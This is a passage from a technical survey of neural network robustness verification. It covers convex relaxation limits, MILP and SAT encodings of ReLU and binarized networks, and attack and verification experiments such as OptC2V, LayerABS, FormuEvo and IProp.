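Many incomplete verifiers, including Fast-Lin and the bound that Kolter and Wong used for certified training, also relax each ReLU as a function of its sum alone. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that none of these methods can give a better bound than a linear program that uses the triangle relaxation at every neuron and computes each neuron's bounds with linear programs of the same kind.

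Salman and colleagues measured how much the limit matters by solving those linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes, in experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years. The table gives their bounds on the adversarial error of MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They ran MIPVerify with a one-hour time limit for the solver.

| Training | ε | Error found by PGD | MIPVerify's bounds | Upper bound, triangle everywhere | Upper bound, Kolter and Wong |
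|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% (exact) | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the adversarially trained network, the best possible triangle bound was 46 points above the error that PGD found. MIPVerify's results show that at least 27 of those points came from the relaxation rather than from adversarial examples that PGD had missed. The relaxation's limit matters much less for the network with certified training, which was trained to have a small bound of this kind.

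Salman and colleagues point out that Anderson and colleagues' relaxation falls outside their framework because it uses each neuron's individual inputs. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) then applied the relaxation to incomplete verification in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. They eliminated z from the inequalities, since an incomplete verifier has no binary variables. In the example, this leaves y ≤ 0.5x₁ and y ≤ 0.5x₂. There can still be exponentially many inequalities, but finding the most violated one again takes linear time.

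They built two verifiers. OptC2V starts from the linear program with triangles and, in each of three rounds, adds the most violated inequality for each neuron. FastC2V needs no linear-programming solver. It starts from DeepPoly, which gives each neuron one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound and substitutes them backwards through the network until only the input pixels remain. FastC2V then finds the point that attains the resulting bound, replaces a neuron's upper bound with a hull inequality wherever the inequality is tighter at that point, and repeats the substitution.

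The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method proved robust, with the mean time per image in brackets. The experiments ran on a 2.3 GHz Xeon processor, and Gurobi 8.1 solved the linear programs. The last column gives the number of images for which PGD found no adversarial example, which is an upper bound on the number any verifier could prove robust.

| Network | ε | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | Upper limit |
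|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (8.7 s) | 201 (51 s) | 429 (137 s) | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 259 (5.6 s) | 392 (57 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 162 (0.9 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 242 (23 s) | 436 (55 s) | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 652 (7.4 s) | 691 (16 s) | 743 (25 s) | 771 (102 s) | 831 |
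| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, adversarial | 2/255 | 359 (2.8 s) | 390 (15 s) | 373 (38 s) | 398 (105 s) | 482 |

FastC2V proved more images robust than the linear program on every network tested except the large convolutional one, and it was faster on all of them. It therefore got past the barrier without having to solve linear programs.

The cuts helped least on the last two networks. On the large convolutional network, OptC2V took four times as long as the plain linear program and proved only 28 more images robust. On the 6 × 100 network, it took 2.7 times as long but more than doubled the number of proofs. The certified network was trained to be provably robust, so the triangle relaxation already settled most of its images.

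Even with the cuts, OptC2V left about half of the possible images on the 6 × 100 network undecided. Part of the remaining looseness comes from treating neurons in the same layer separately. kPoly, an incomplete verifier that relaxes small groups of neurons together, proved slightly more images robust on that network (441), though OptC2V did better on five of the seven networks tested. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. Verifiers that run branch and bound on GPUs have since adopted cutting planes.

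### Grouping the inputs

In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) looked for a compromise between the small big-M model and the large extended one. They divide a neuron's inputs into groups and formulate the neuron in terms of those groups. One input per group gives the neuron's full convex hull, and using fewer groups makes the model smaller but the relaxation looser.

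The way the inputs are grouped also affects how tight the relaxation is. For example, take the neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3), with every input between 0 and 1, at the point (1, 1, 0, 0). The true output is 0, but the big-M relaxation allows 0.5. If the groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the group sums are 2 and 0, which is a corner of their possible range, so the relaxation allows only 0. If the groups are {1, 3} and {2, 4}, both sums are 1, the midpoint of their range, and the relaxation allows 0.5, just as big-M does.

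Tsay and colleagues therefore propose strategies for choosing the groups, and report that the intermediate models outperformed existing formulations in their experiments. Bound tightening can improve these models further, because the bounds on a group's sum can reflect dependencies between its inputs.

### SART: fewer binary variables

All of these formulations still use one binary variable per unstable neuron. In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) show that some of those variables are unnecessary. They write max(0, a) as (a + |a|)/2, since a solver can minimise a positive multiple of |a| without a binary variable.

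Suppose the solver minimises the margin 2h₁ − 3h₂ between the right class and a wrong one, where h₁ and h₂ are neurons in the last hidden layer. Overestimating h₁ would raise the margin, so the minimisation pushes h₁ down to its true value, and the constraints h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ a₁ are enough. Overestimating h₂ would lower the margin, so h₂ still needs its upper constraints and its binary variable. If half of the weights are positive, this layer needs only half as many binary variables.

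Earlier layers feed into constraints instead of directly into the margin, so each of their unstable neurons keeps a binary variable. Xu and colleagues prove that no complete method of this kind can avoid this unless P = NP. Their verifier, LayerABS, therefore works through the layers in order, treating each as if it were the last. This reduces the computation needed for every bound, and the tighter bounds make more neurons stable in later layers.

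Xu and colleagues also find that the worst case is least severe when a layer has as many positive weights as negative ones. A neuron's lower bound needs binary variables for one sign, and its upper bound needs them for the other. With ten unstable neurons in the preceding layer, an even split leaves at most 64 patterns to try in that layer, while a nine-to-one split leaves up to 514.

On its own, the new encoding reduced verification time by up to 34.4% compared with a standard MILP. LayerABS reduced it by up to 58.3% compared with MIPVerify (a speedup of about 2.4 times), 74.5% compared with Marabou (3.9 times) and 66.7% compared with β-CROWN (3 times). These figures are best cases, not averages. β-CROWN is a strong branch-and-bound verifier that runs on GPUs, but it dates from 2021, so the comparison doesn't show how LayerABS would do against more recent GPU verifiers.

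Xu and colleagues also write the standard encoding with a single constant M for both the lower and upper bounds. Tjeng and colleagues had found this to be far slower than using separate bounds. If Xu and colleagues' standard MILP baseline uses this version, the 34.4% may overstate the benefit.

### FormuEvo: formulations found by a language model

*FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search for better formulations. The system keeps a population of eight formulations, each written as a program that calls Gurobi. In each of five generations, the model uses Gurobi's statistics on the current formulations, such as the quality of the relaxation and the amount of branching, to write eight new formulations by combining or changing the current ones. The system runs these on 100 easy problems and keeps the fastest. The default model is GPT-5.4-mini, and a full run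 on the travelling salesman problem cost about $2.

One of the seven test problems is neural network verification, posed as a search for the adversarial example with the smallest l1 distance, much like Fischetti and Jo's attack. On 100 harder problems, with Gurobi 10, a single thread and a limit of 600 seconds, the results were as follows:

| Formulation | Mean time | Solved | Fastest on |
|---|---|---|---|
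| Tjeng and colleagues | 69.5 s | 71 | 9 |
| EvoCut | 67.6 s | 73 | 13 |
| FormuEvo | 21.4 s | 86 | 78 |

EvoCut, an earlier system that uses a language model only to add cuts to an existing formulation, saved less than 3% of the time here. FormuEvo's formulation was about 3.2 times as fast as the standard one. Yuan and colleagues' headline speedup of 5.5 times comes from a different problem, based on a question from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They did not compare FormuEvo with a GPU verifier, or with the hull cuts or partition-based formulations that people had already designed for verification.

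FormuEvo accepts a formulation if it gives the known optimal values on the test problems. This test is weaker than the proofs that Anderson and colleagues give for their inequalities. A formulation could pass it and still exclude a real adversarial example on some other input, and the solver would then report a false proof of robustness. Someone would have to prove that such a formulation is equivalent to the original before using it for verification.

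## Narodytska and colleagues: binarized networks as SAT problems

All the networks so far have had real-valued weights, which a SAT solver cannot handle directly. In a binarized network, the weights and activations take only the values −1 and +1. Such a network needs one bit per weight and runs on fast bit operations, which suits phones and embedded devices. It is also already close to a Boolean formula. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) completed the translation and gave the formula to a SAT solver. They believed they were the first to verify deep networks through an exact Boolean encoding, although another group was doing the same at about the same time.

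### From a neuron to a count

A binarized network is a chain of blocks. Each block receives a list of values that are all −1 or +1, and computes each of its neurons in three steps:

1. The linear map multiplies the inputs by the neuron's weights and adds a bias b, giving y.
2. Batch normalisation rescales the result to z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of y during training, and α and γ are learned constants.
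3. The sign function outputs +1 if z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise.

Both y and z can be fractions, but the formula can leave them out. If α is positive, z ≥ 0 exactly when the weighted sum of the inputs is at least μ − b − σγ/α. The weighted sum is always a whole number, so rounding this threshold up doesn't change the output. If α is negative, the inequality reverses and the threshold is rounded down. If α is zero, the output is constant.

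For example, a neuron with weights (+1, −1, +1, +1), b = 0, α = 0.5, μ = 1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1 has a threshold of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. This rounds up to 1, so the neuron outputs +1 when x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 1. Each of the four terms is +1 or −1, so if t of them are +1, the sum is t − (4 − t) = 2t − 4, which reaches 1 only if t is at least 3. The second term is +1 when x₂ is −1. If +1 means true and −1 means false, the neuron outputs true if and only if at least 3 of x₁, not-x₂, x₃ and x₄ are true.

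This is a cardinality constraint, a condition on how many literals in a list are true (a literal is a variable or its negation). Every neuron in the network reduces to such a constraint in the same way. For a neuron with n inputs and a rounded threshold C, the required number of true literals is (n + C)/2, rounded up.

### Counting with clauses

A SAT solver accepts only clauses, so the count must be written as clauses. For the neuron above, one could list the combinations directly. If the output is true, every pair of literals must include a true one, which takes six clauses. If any three literals are true, the output must be true, which takes four more. But this method needs about 10²⁹ clauses for a neuron with 100 inputs and a required count of 50.

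Narodytska and colleagues use a sequential counter instead, an encoding from Sinz, in *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints*. It goes through the literals in order and keeps a running total in unary, with one extra variable for "at least 1 so far", another for "at least 2 so far", and so on. If all four inputs of the example are true, the extra variables take these values:

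| Literal | Its value | At least 1 so far | At least 2 so far | At least 3 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | true | true | false | false |
| not-x₂ | false | true | false | false |
| x₃ | true | true | true | false |
| x₄ | true | true | true | true |

The bottom right entry is the neuron's output. An entry r is true if the entry q above it is true, or if the entry p to the left of q and the current literal l are both true. Four clauses express this:

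- not q, or r
- not p, or not l, or r
- not r, or q, or p
- not r, or q, or l

A neuron with n inputs and a required count of k therefore needs n · k extra variables and at most about 4 · n · k clauses. The four-input neuron needs 39 clauses this way, compared with 10 when the combinations are listed. The neuron with 100 inputs needs 5,000 extra variables and at most about 20,000 clauses.

Sinz designed the counter for constraints that must hold, such as "at most k of these n variables are true". Such constraints need only one direction of each definition, for a total of 2nk + n − 3k − 1 clauses. A neuron's output can be true or false, so its encoding needs both directions and is about twice as large.

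Sinz also gives a more compact encoding that adds the literals up in binary, with at most about 7n clauses and 2n extra variables. Unit propagation doesn't detect every violation in this encoding, so the solver may have to search to find out that a count is wrong. With the sequential counter, propagation sets all the other variables to false as soon as k variables are true in an "at most k" constraint. Wynn (2018), in *A comparison of encodings for cardinality constraints in a SAT solver*, found the sequential counter the fastest of three encodings on a range of combinatorial problems, but noted that earlier studies had reached contradictory conclusions.

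### The perturbation and the wrong label

The formula for the whole network joins the formulas for its blocks. To ask about robustness, Narodytska and colleagues add two conditions.

The first limits the perturbation. Pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the change to each pixel is a whole number between −ε and ε, and standard methods turn such bounds into clauses. In their experiments the network makes this part easier, because its first two layers normalise each pixel and take the sign, so all that matters is which side of a learned threshold the pixel falls on. Suppose the threshold is 99.5 and ε is 5. A pixel at 120 always stays above the threshold, so its sign is fixed. A pixel at 103 can fall to 98, so the solver can choose either sign, and it only has to search over which of these borderline pixels to flip.

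The second condition is that the network gives a wrong label. The last layer has no sign function and produces one score per class. The encoding compares two classes by subtracting their scores. Each weight is −1 or +1, so the difference between two weights is −2, 0 or 2. Inputs with a difference of 0 drop out, and the rest form another cardinality constraint. The encoding only has to require that some other class outscores the correct one, without ranking all the classes.

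A satisfying assignment gives an adversarial example, and a proof that none exists shows that the network is robust on that image. The same formula can answer other questions, such as whether compressing a network has changed its behaviour. In that case, the solver searches for an input that the two versions label differently. Narodytska and colleagues describe this check, but their experiments cover only robustness.

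### Splitting the network in two

The formulas are large, and a solver that treats them as an undifferentiated list of clauses ignores the order of the layers. Narodytska and colleagues therefore also tried a guided search. They cut the formula after the first block. One part, the generator, contains the perturbation limit and the first block. The other, the verifier, contains the remaining blocks and the wrong-label condition. The only variables they share are the outputs of the first block, of which the test network has 200. The search goes as follows:

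1. Solve the generator. This gives an allowed perturbation and the first-block outputs it produces.
2. Fix those outputs in the verifier and solve it. If it has a solution, the perturbation is an adversarial example.
3. If it has none, ask the solver which of the fixed outputs it used to prove this. Add a clause to the generator that forbids that combination, and return to step 1.
4. If the generator has no solutions left, the network is robust on this image.

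Step 3 makes the search practical. Suppose the solver's proof used only three of the 200 outputs, with the 3rd and 40th true and the 17th false. Any pattern with those three values must also fail, whatever the other 197 are, so one new clause, "not y₃, or y₁₇, or not y₄₀", rules out all 2¹⁹⁷ of them. Logicians call the forbidden combination an interpolant because it contains only variables that the two parts share, follows from the generator's proposal and contradicts the verifier.

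### Results on three versions of MNIST

The test network has four internal blocks, with 200 neurons in the first and 100 in each of the others, followed by the output layer. Narodytska and colleagues trained it on MNIST and on two harder variants. In MNIST-rot the digits appear at random angles, and in MNIST-back-image they have a patch of a photograph behind them. Test accuracy was 95.7% on MNIST, 71% on MNIST-rot and 70% on MNIST-back-image.

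For each dataset they took 200 correctly classified test images, 20 per digit, and allowed 300 seconds per image. They used Glucose as the SAT solver and SCIP as the integer-programming solver, but do not say what machine ran them. All three methods first searched for changes to only the half of the pixels to which the network's output was most sensitive, then searched the whole image if that failed. The table shows how many of the 200 images each method settled, with the mean time for those images in brackets.

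| Dataset | ε (grey levels) | Plain SAT | Integer programming | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 180 (77 s) | 130 (32 s) | 171 (34 s) |
| MNIST | 3 | 187 (78 s) | 148 (29 s) | 181 (35 s) |
| MNIST | 5 | 191 (80 s) | 165 (29 s) | 188 (36 s) |
| MNIST-rot | 1 | 179 (57 s) | 125 (11 s) | 197 (14 s) |
| MNIST-rot | 3 | 193 (62 s) | 155 (9 s) | 198 (14 s) |
| MNIST-rot | 5 | 196 (63 s) | 170 (11 s) | 198 (14 s) |
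| MNIST-back-image | 1 | 191 (18 s) | 143 (41 s) | 191 (13 s) |
| MNIST-back-image | 3 | 107 (44 s) | 67 (53 s) | 119 (45 s) |
| MNIST-back-image | 5 | 104 (49 s) | 70 (54 s) | 116 (47 s) |

The times leave out images on which a method ran out of time, so comparing them can be misleading. Integer programming has lower times than plain SAT on MNIST, but at ε = 1 it settled 50 fewer images, and the ones it missed were probably harder. Guided search was faster than plain SAT in almost every row, though on MNIST it settled slightly fewer images.

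"Settled" covers both adversarial examples and proofs of robustness, and Narodytska and colleagues report the proofs separately only for MNIST-back-image. At ε = 1, plain SAT and guided search each proved 138 of the 200 images robust, and integer programming proved 96. At ε = 3, plain SAT proved 20, guided search 21 and integer programming 5. At ε = 5, plain SAT proved 3, guided search 4 and integer programming none. For the other 196 images at ε = 5, guided search found adversarial examples for 112 and left 84 undecided.

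These radii are small. Five grey levels is about 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1, a fifth of the smallest radius at which Tjeng and colleagues verified their MNIST networks.

### SAT against integer programming

Both solvers worked on the same network and started from the same integer inequalities. The SAT solver settled more images in all nine settings, even though its encoding was much larger. The SAT formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, while the integer program needs roughly one 0-1 variable per neuron.

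A likely reason is that the linear relaxation constrains a sign function only loosely. In the four-input example, the relaxation can set every input halfway between −1 and +1. The weighted sum is then 0, and the big-M constraints allow the output, on a scale from 0 to 1, to be anything up to 0.8, including 0.5, which is again halfway. The same can happen in every later layer, up to the scores. Branch and bound can therefore prune very little until it has fixed a large share of the neurons. A SAT solver doesn't use the relaxation, and it learns a clause from every conflict.

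The choice of solver could also have played a part, as it did when Tjeng and colleagues replaced Gurobi with open-source solvers. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, repeated the comparison on different networks, with CPLEX as the integer programming solver. The SAT solver was again faster and settled more images. However, both studies used a plain integer program, without the improvements Khalil and colleagues published in 2019. The result also doesn't apply to ReLU networks, whose real-valued sums have no such compact Boolean form.

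More recent evidence suggests that learning from conflicts matters more than encoding the network as clauses. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested three solvers on 125 robustness problems with no adversarial example, with 500 seconds and 16 GB of memory each. CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, worked on clauses and solved 77. RoundingSat solved 123. It represents each neuron as a linear inequality over Boolean variables, much as an integer program does, but searches by learning from conflicts. Yang and colleagues' own solver handles cardinality constraints directly, an idea that Jia and Rinard introduced, and solved all 125.

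### Sharing sums between neurons

In *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017) independently developed a SAT encoding, using methods from hardware verification. They treat each neuron as a small circuit that compares the inputs with the weights bit by bit, counts the matches and checks whether at least half the bits match. They connect these circuits, add one for the property being verified, and use standard chip-design tools to convert the result into clauses.

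They also prove that verifying binarized networks is NP-complete, so the problem is still hard in the worst case even with binary weights. As in Katz and colleagues' proof for ReLU networks, each clause becomes a neuron. For "x₃ or not-x₅ or x₆", the neuron computes −x₃ + x₅ − x₆ − 2, which is positive only if all three parts are false.

Narodytska and colleagues encode each neuron separately, whereas Cheng and colleagues look for computations that neurons in the same layer have in common. Suppose a second neuron takes the same four inputs as the one above, with weights (+1, −1, +1, −1). Both neurons count how many of x₁, not-x₂ and x₃ are true, so they can share one counter for this. The first neuron then adds x₄ and the second adds not-x₄. If several neurons have the same weights for some set of inputs, the saving is the number of inputs in the set times one less than the number of neurons,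 which is 3 in this example.

Real-valued weights almost never coincide like this, but binary ones often do. Finding the largest saving is NP-hard, and Cheng and colleagues show that even getting arbitrarily close to it in polynomial time is very probably impossible. They use a greedy method that picks a good group for each neuron in turn.

They tested the idea on networks with three hidden layers, for MNIST and for German traffic signs. They checked whether any input gives two particular classes a high score at once, such as an image that the network confidently labels as both a stop sign and a priority-road sign. They ran the SAT solver CryptoMiniSat with 16 threads on an 18-core cloud machine with 250 GB of memory and a limit of 90 minutes. The second column gives the score that both classes had to reach, as a share of the maximum.

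| Network | Score | Answer | Without factoring | With factoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | 18% | input exists | 2 min 16 s | 54 s |
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | 30% | input exists | 2 min 20 s | 57 s |
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | 60% | input exists | timeout | 10 min 50 s |
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | 90% | impossible | 2 min 5 s | 1 min |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 | 18% | input exists | 10 min 28 s | 4 min 9 s |
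| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 | 30% | input exists | 10 min 47 s | 4 min 52 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 | 40% | input exists | 10 min 48 s | 4 min 19 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 | 60% | unknown | timeout | timeout |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 | 95% | impossible | 31 min 25 s | 41 min 9 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 1000 | 12% | input exists | out of memory | 9 min 41 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 1000 | 18% | input exists | out of memory | 9 min 44 s |
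| Traffic signs, 3 × 1000 | 30% | input exists | out of memory | 9 min 28 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 1000 | 40% | input exists | out of memory | 9 min 35 s |

Factoring usually cut the solving time by more than half, and without it the largest network did not fit in memory. But all four answers for that network are examples of bad inputs, which are generally easier to find than proofs that none exist. Only two of the thirteen runs ended in a proof, and factoring slowed one of those two down. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the runs at 60% timed out because the question was close to the point where the answer changes from yes to no.

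These results also don't measure robustness, because the solver could choose any input, including images that look nothing like a traffic sign. The times therefore aren't comparable with those of Narodytska and colleagues.

### Networks designed for SAT solvers

In the 2020 paper, Narodytska and colleagues asked which features of a binarized network make its SAT formula hard to solve, and whether training could avoid them. They identified two problems in individual neurons.

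Every weight is −1 or +1, so every neuron's count includes all of its inputs. The solver can also infer very little from a count whose result it doesn't know. For example, suppose the constraint is "at least 3 of x₁, not-x₂, x₃ and x₄", and x₁ is false. If the neuron's output must be true, unit propagation immediately sets the other three literals to true. If the output is still unknown, the solver can't infer the value of any of them. Most outputs are unknown for most of the search, so the solver has to make many guesses before it reaches a conflict.

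For the first problem, they allow a weight of zero. Training a binarized network already involves keeping a real-valued copy of each weight, whose sign the network uses. They set the weight to zero whenever the real value is below 0.03 or 0.04 in magnitude, depending on the dataset. For the second, they apply the stability loss of Xiao and colleagues to the input of the sign function. Stability helps even more here than in a ReLU network, because a stable sign neuron is a constant and its whole counter disappears from the formula, whereas a stable ReLU may still be a linear function of its inputs. On average, about 40% of the neurons became stable.

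They trained networks with hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons. The MNIST results show the effect on the formula, with sizes averaged over 100 images at ε = 5:

| Training | Test accuracy | Non-zero weights | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binarized | 96.5% | 623,000 | – | – |
| With zero weights | 96.4% | 32,000 | 63,000 | 224,000 |
| Zero weights, stability loss | 95.9% | 32,000 | 42,000 | 146,000 |
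| Zero weights, l1 regularisation | 96.0% | 20,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Zero weights, l1, stability loss | 95.2% | 20,000 | 11,000 | 33,000 |

The first row has no formula sizes because, on most images, the encoding needed more than 10 GB of memory or the solver ran out of time. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. On Fashion-MNIST and MNIST-back-image, the sparse networks were more accurate than the ordinary ones.

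Glucose solved at least 95% of the images in all but one setting, with a limit of 100 seconds per image and radii from 1 to 20 grey levels. The stability loss made solving three to six times faster. Narodytska and colleagues estimate an overall speedup of 10 to 20 times over earlier work, but that figure compares different networks because they could not solve the ordinary version of this one.

As with ReLU networks, making a network easier to verify can make it less robust. At ε = 5 on MNIST, the solver found adversarial examples for 13 of 100 images on the network with zero weights and l1 regularisation. The last network in the table, which was also trained with the stability loss, allows fast proofs, but the solver found adversarial examples for 43 images. The effect was not consistent across datasets.

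Smaller formulas also make it possible to count adversarial examples, not just check whether one exists. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) had introduced this use of binarized networks, with a program that estimates how many solutions a formula has. According to Narodytska and colleagues, this program took 24 hours on a network with about 50,000 weights and left many problems unsolved. On the sparse networks, the same kind of program finished within ten minutes for 70% to 100% of the images that had an adversarial example at ε = 5. About 4% to 7% of the possible binarized inputs around such an image were adversarial on MNIST, and about 16% on MNIST-back-image. Narodytska and colleagues knew of no efficient way to get such estimates from an integer program.

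## Khalil and colleagues: integer programming against binarized networks

In Narodytska and colleagues' experiments, a SAT solver gave an answer for more images than an integer-programming solver did. But a SAT solver only answers yes or no, while an integer program can also search for the most damaging perturbation. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) formulates this search as an integer program. Solvers could handle it only for small networks, so Khalil and colleagues also developed IProp, a heuristic that solves a much smaller program for each layer. Others have since used the same kind of model for verification.

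### Why gradients mislead

The output of a sign function changes only when its input crosses the threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives a gradient attack no direction in which to change the input. The usual remedy is to compute the gradient on a substitute network, which replaces sign(a) with a when a lies between −1 and 1. The replacement has a slope of 1 in that range, but the resulting gradient can point in the wrong direction.

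Suppose an attacker wants to raise the sum of three neurons' outputs by changing one pixel by at most 0.1. The neurons' input sums are −0.5, −0.5 and −0.05, so all three output −1. Brightening the pixel raises the first two input sums and lowers the third, each by as much as the pixel changes. The substitute's gradient is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the attack brightens the pixel. No output changes, because the first two input sums rise only to −0.4. Darkening the pixel by 0.05 would have raised the third to 0 and switched that neuron's output to +1.

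Khalil and colleagues found the same problem in a trained network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons. When they varied a single input and plotted the scores of two classes, the substitute's scores changed quite differently from the real ones.

Galloway and colleagues (2018) warn in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* that some binarized networks mask their gradients and so seem more robust than they are.

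### The attack as an integer program

The integer program works on the real network. Let x be the original image, p the change to it, and a the weighted sum of a neuron. The binary variable h is 1 if the neuron outputs +1 and 0 if it outputs −1, so the output is 2h − 1. If L and U are bounds on a, the program is to maximise the target class's score minus the predicted class's score, subject to:

- a = Σ w(x + p) for each neuron in the first hidden layer
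- a = Σ w(2h − 1) for each later neuron and each class score, where the h's belong to the previous layer
- a ≤ U · h for each hidden neuron
- a ≥ L · (1 − h) for each hidden neuron
- −ε ≤ p ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + p ≤ 1 for each pixel

The third and fourth lines are big-M constraints that force h to match the sign of a. When a is 0, they allow either value of h, although the network would output +1. Batch normalisation adds only a linear step.

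If the optimum is positive, the solution is the adversarial example with the largest lead for the target class. A negative optimum doesn't by itself prove robustness, because Khalil and colleagues tried only one target class per image, the one with the second-highest score.

Khalil and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons, and others with three to five layers of 100, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Test accuracy was 90–95% on MNIST and 80–90% on Fashion-MNIST. They attacked 100 test images from each dataset, using Gurobi on a cluster of five machines with 64 cores each.

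At ε = 0.01, Gurobi solved every problem for the network with two layers of 100 neurons, in 27 seconds on average. Doubling the width to 200 raised the average to 777 seconds. For larger radii, most runs reached the limit of 1,800 seconds and returned only the best attack found by then. Khalil and colleagues mainly blame the weak linear relaxation.

### IProp: one layer at a time

IProp avoids solving for the whole network at once. It decides what the last hidden layer should output and then works back towards the image:

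1. Find the ideal output of each neuron in the last hidden layer. This is +1 if the neuron's weight for the target class is larger than its weight for the predicted class, and −1 if it is smaller. If the weights are equal, the neuron doesn't matter.
2. Take the neurons that already have their ideal output, and add a small random sample of those that don't. Their ideal outputs are the targets for this round.
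3. Solve an integer program to find outputs of the previous layer that meet as many targets as possible. If several solutions are equally good, choose the one closest to that layer's current outputs. These outputs become the new targets, and the step repeats until it reaches the first hidden layer.
4. Solve one more integer program to find a perturbation within ε that meets as many of the first layer's targets as possible.
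5. Run the real network on the perturbed image. Keep the perturbation if it improves the target's margin, then return to step 2.

Each program is still NP-hard in theory, but it covers only one layer. Gurobi solved these programs to optimality within a few seconds for networks with two to five hidden layers and 100 to 500 neurons.

A small network with two hidden layers shows how a round can succeed or fail. Suppose the image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and ε is 0.1. The first layer has three neurons:

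- u₁ is +1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1
- u₂ is +1 if x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0
- u₃ is +1 if x₂ − x₁ ≥ −0.5

The first-layer neurons output u₁ = −1, u₂ = +1 and u₃ = +1. The second layer computes v₁ = sign(u₁ + u₂ − u₃) and v₂ = sign(u₁ − u₂ + u₃), which are both −1. If the target's margin is 2v₁ + 2v₂, it is now −4, and the ideal output for both second-layer neurons is +1.

Suppose IProp samples v₁ as its target. Step 3 can make v₁ = +1 by changing a single first-layer output, either u₁ or u₃. If it picks u₁, step 4 raises both pixels by 0.05, which brings their sum to 1. All three first-layer neurons now output +1, so v₁ and v₂ do as well. The margin rises to 4, and the attack succeeds.

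If step 3 picks u₃ instead, step 4 has to bring x₂ − x₁ below −0.5. The lowest value within ε is −0.3, so the round fails. The program in step 3 doesn't account for this limit, because ε appears only in step 4.

IProp takes small samples and stays close to the current outputs to make such failures less likely. It starts by sampling 5% of the layer's width and halves the sample size after every five rounds without improvement. It can still miss adversarial examples, so a failed IProp attack, like a failed PGD attack, does not prove that there are none.

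Khalil and colleagues compared IProp with an iterated fast gradient sign method, which is closely related to PGD and uses the substitute network. They state a limit of 3 minutes per image for all methods, although the full integer program evidently had longer. They plot the success rates but don't tabulate them. On small networks with small ε, IProp changed the label almost as often as the full integer program did, and it still worked on larger networks, where the full program did poorly. It also succeeded more often than the gradient attack for nearly all networks and values of ε.

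The gradient attack improved little after about 30 seconds, and IProp typically overtook it a few seconds later. Starting IProp from the result of a five-second gradient attack could raise IProp's success rate considerably.

### The hull of a single sign neuron

Proving robustness requires an upper bound on the margin, so the relaxation matters more than it does for an attack. In *Single-neuron convexifications for binarized neural networks*, Han and Gómez (2021) derived the convex hull of one sign neuron, much as Anderson and colleagues had done for the ReLU.

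The hull tightens the relaxation of the neuron that Narodytska and colleagues' encoding turned into "at least 3 of 4 literals are true." Let the literals be t₁ to t₄, each 0 or 1, and let h be the output. The big-M constraints include 3h ≤ t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄. If t₁ = t₂ = 0 and t₃ = t₄ = 1, the true output is 0, but the big-M relaxation allows h = 2/3, which the hull excludes.

If at least three of the four literals are true, every pair includes a true one. The hull therefore satisfies h ≤ t₁ + t₂, which forces h to be 0 here. It also satisfies a similar inequality for every other pair, and one like 2h ≤ t₁ + t₂ + t₃ for every set of three. As with the ReLU hull, there are exponentially many inequalities, so a solver adds only the violated ones.

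These cuts tighten the relaxation but don't seem to speed up verification. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, tested them on Han and Gómez's own networks with black-and-white MNIST images, where ε is the number of pixels that may flip. With one layer of 128 neurons and ε = 2, the cuts lowered the relaxation's average bound on the margin from 80.9 to 19.1 but raised the time per image from 9 to 27.5 seconds.

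With two layers of 128 neurons and five flips, the bound fell only from 45.0 to 43.3, while the time rose from 65 seconds to almost 20 minutes. Four of the ten images reached the time limit. The hull describes each neuron separately, and its benefit shrank as the networks became deeper and the perturbations larger.

### Inequalities from one layer to the next

Kim and Luedtke instead look for restrictions implied by the preceding layers. Their method works forwards from the perturbation set and is strongest at finding proofs, whereas IProp works backwards and can only find attacks.

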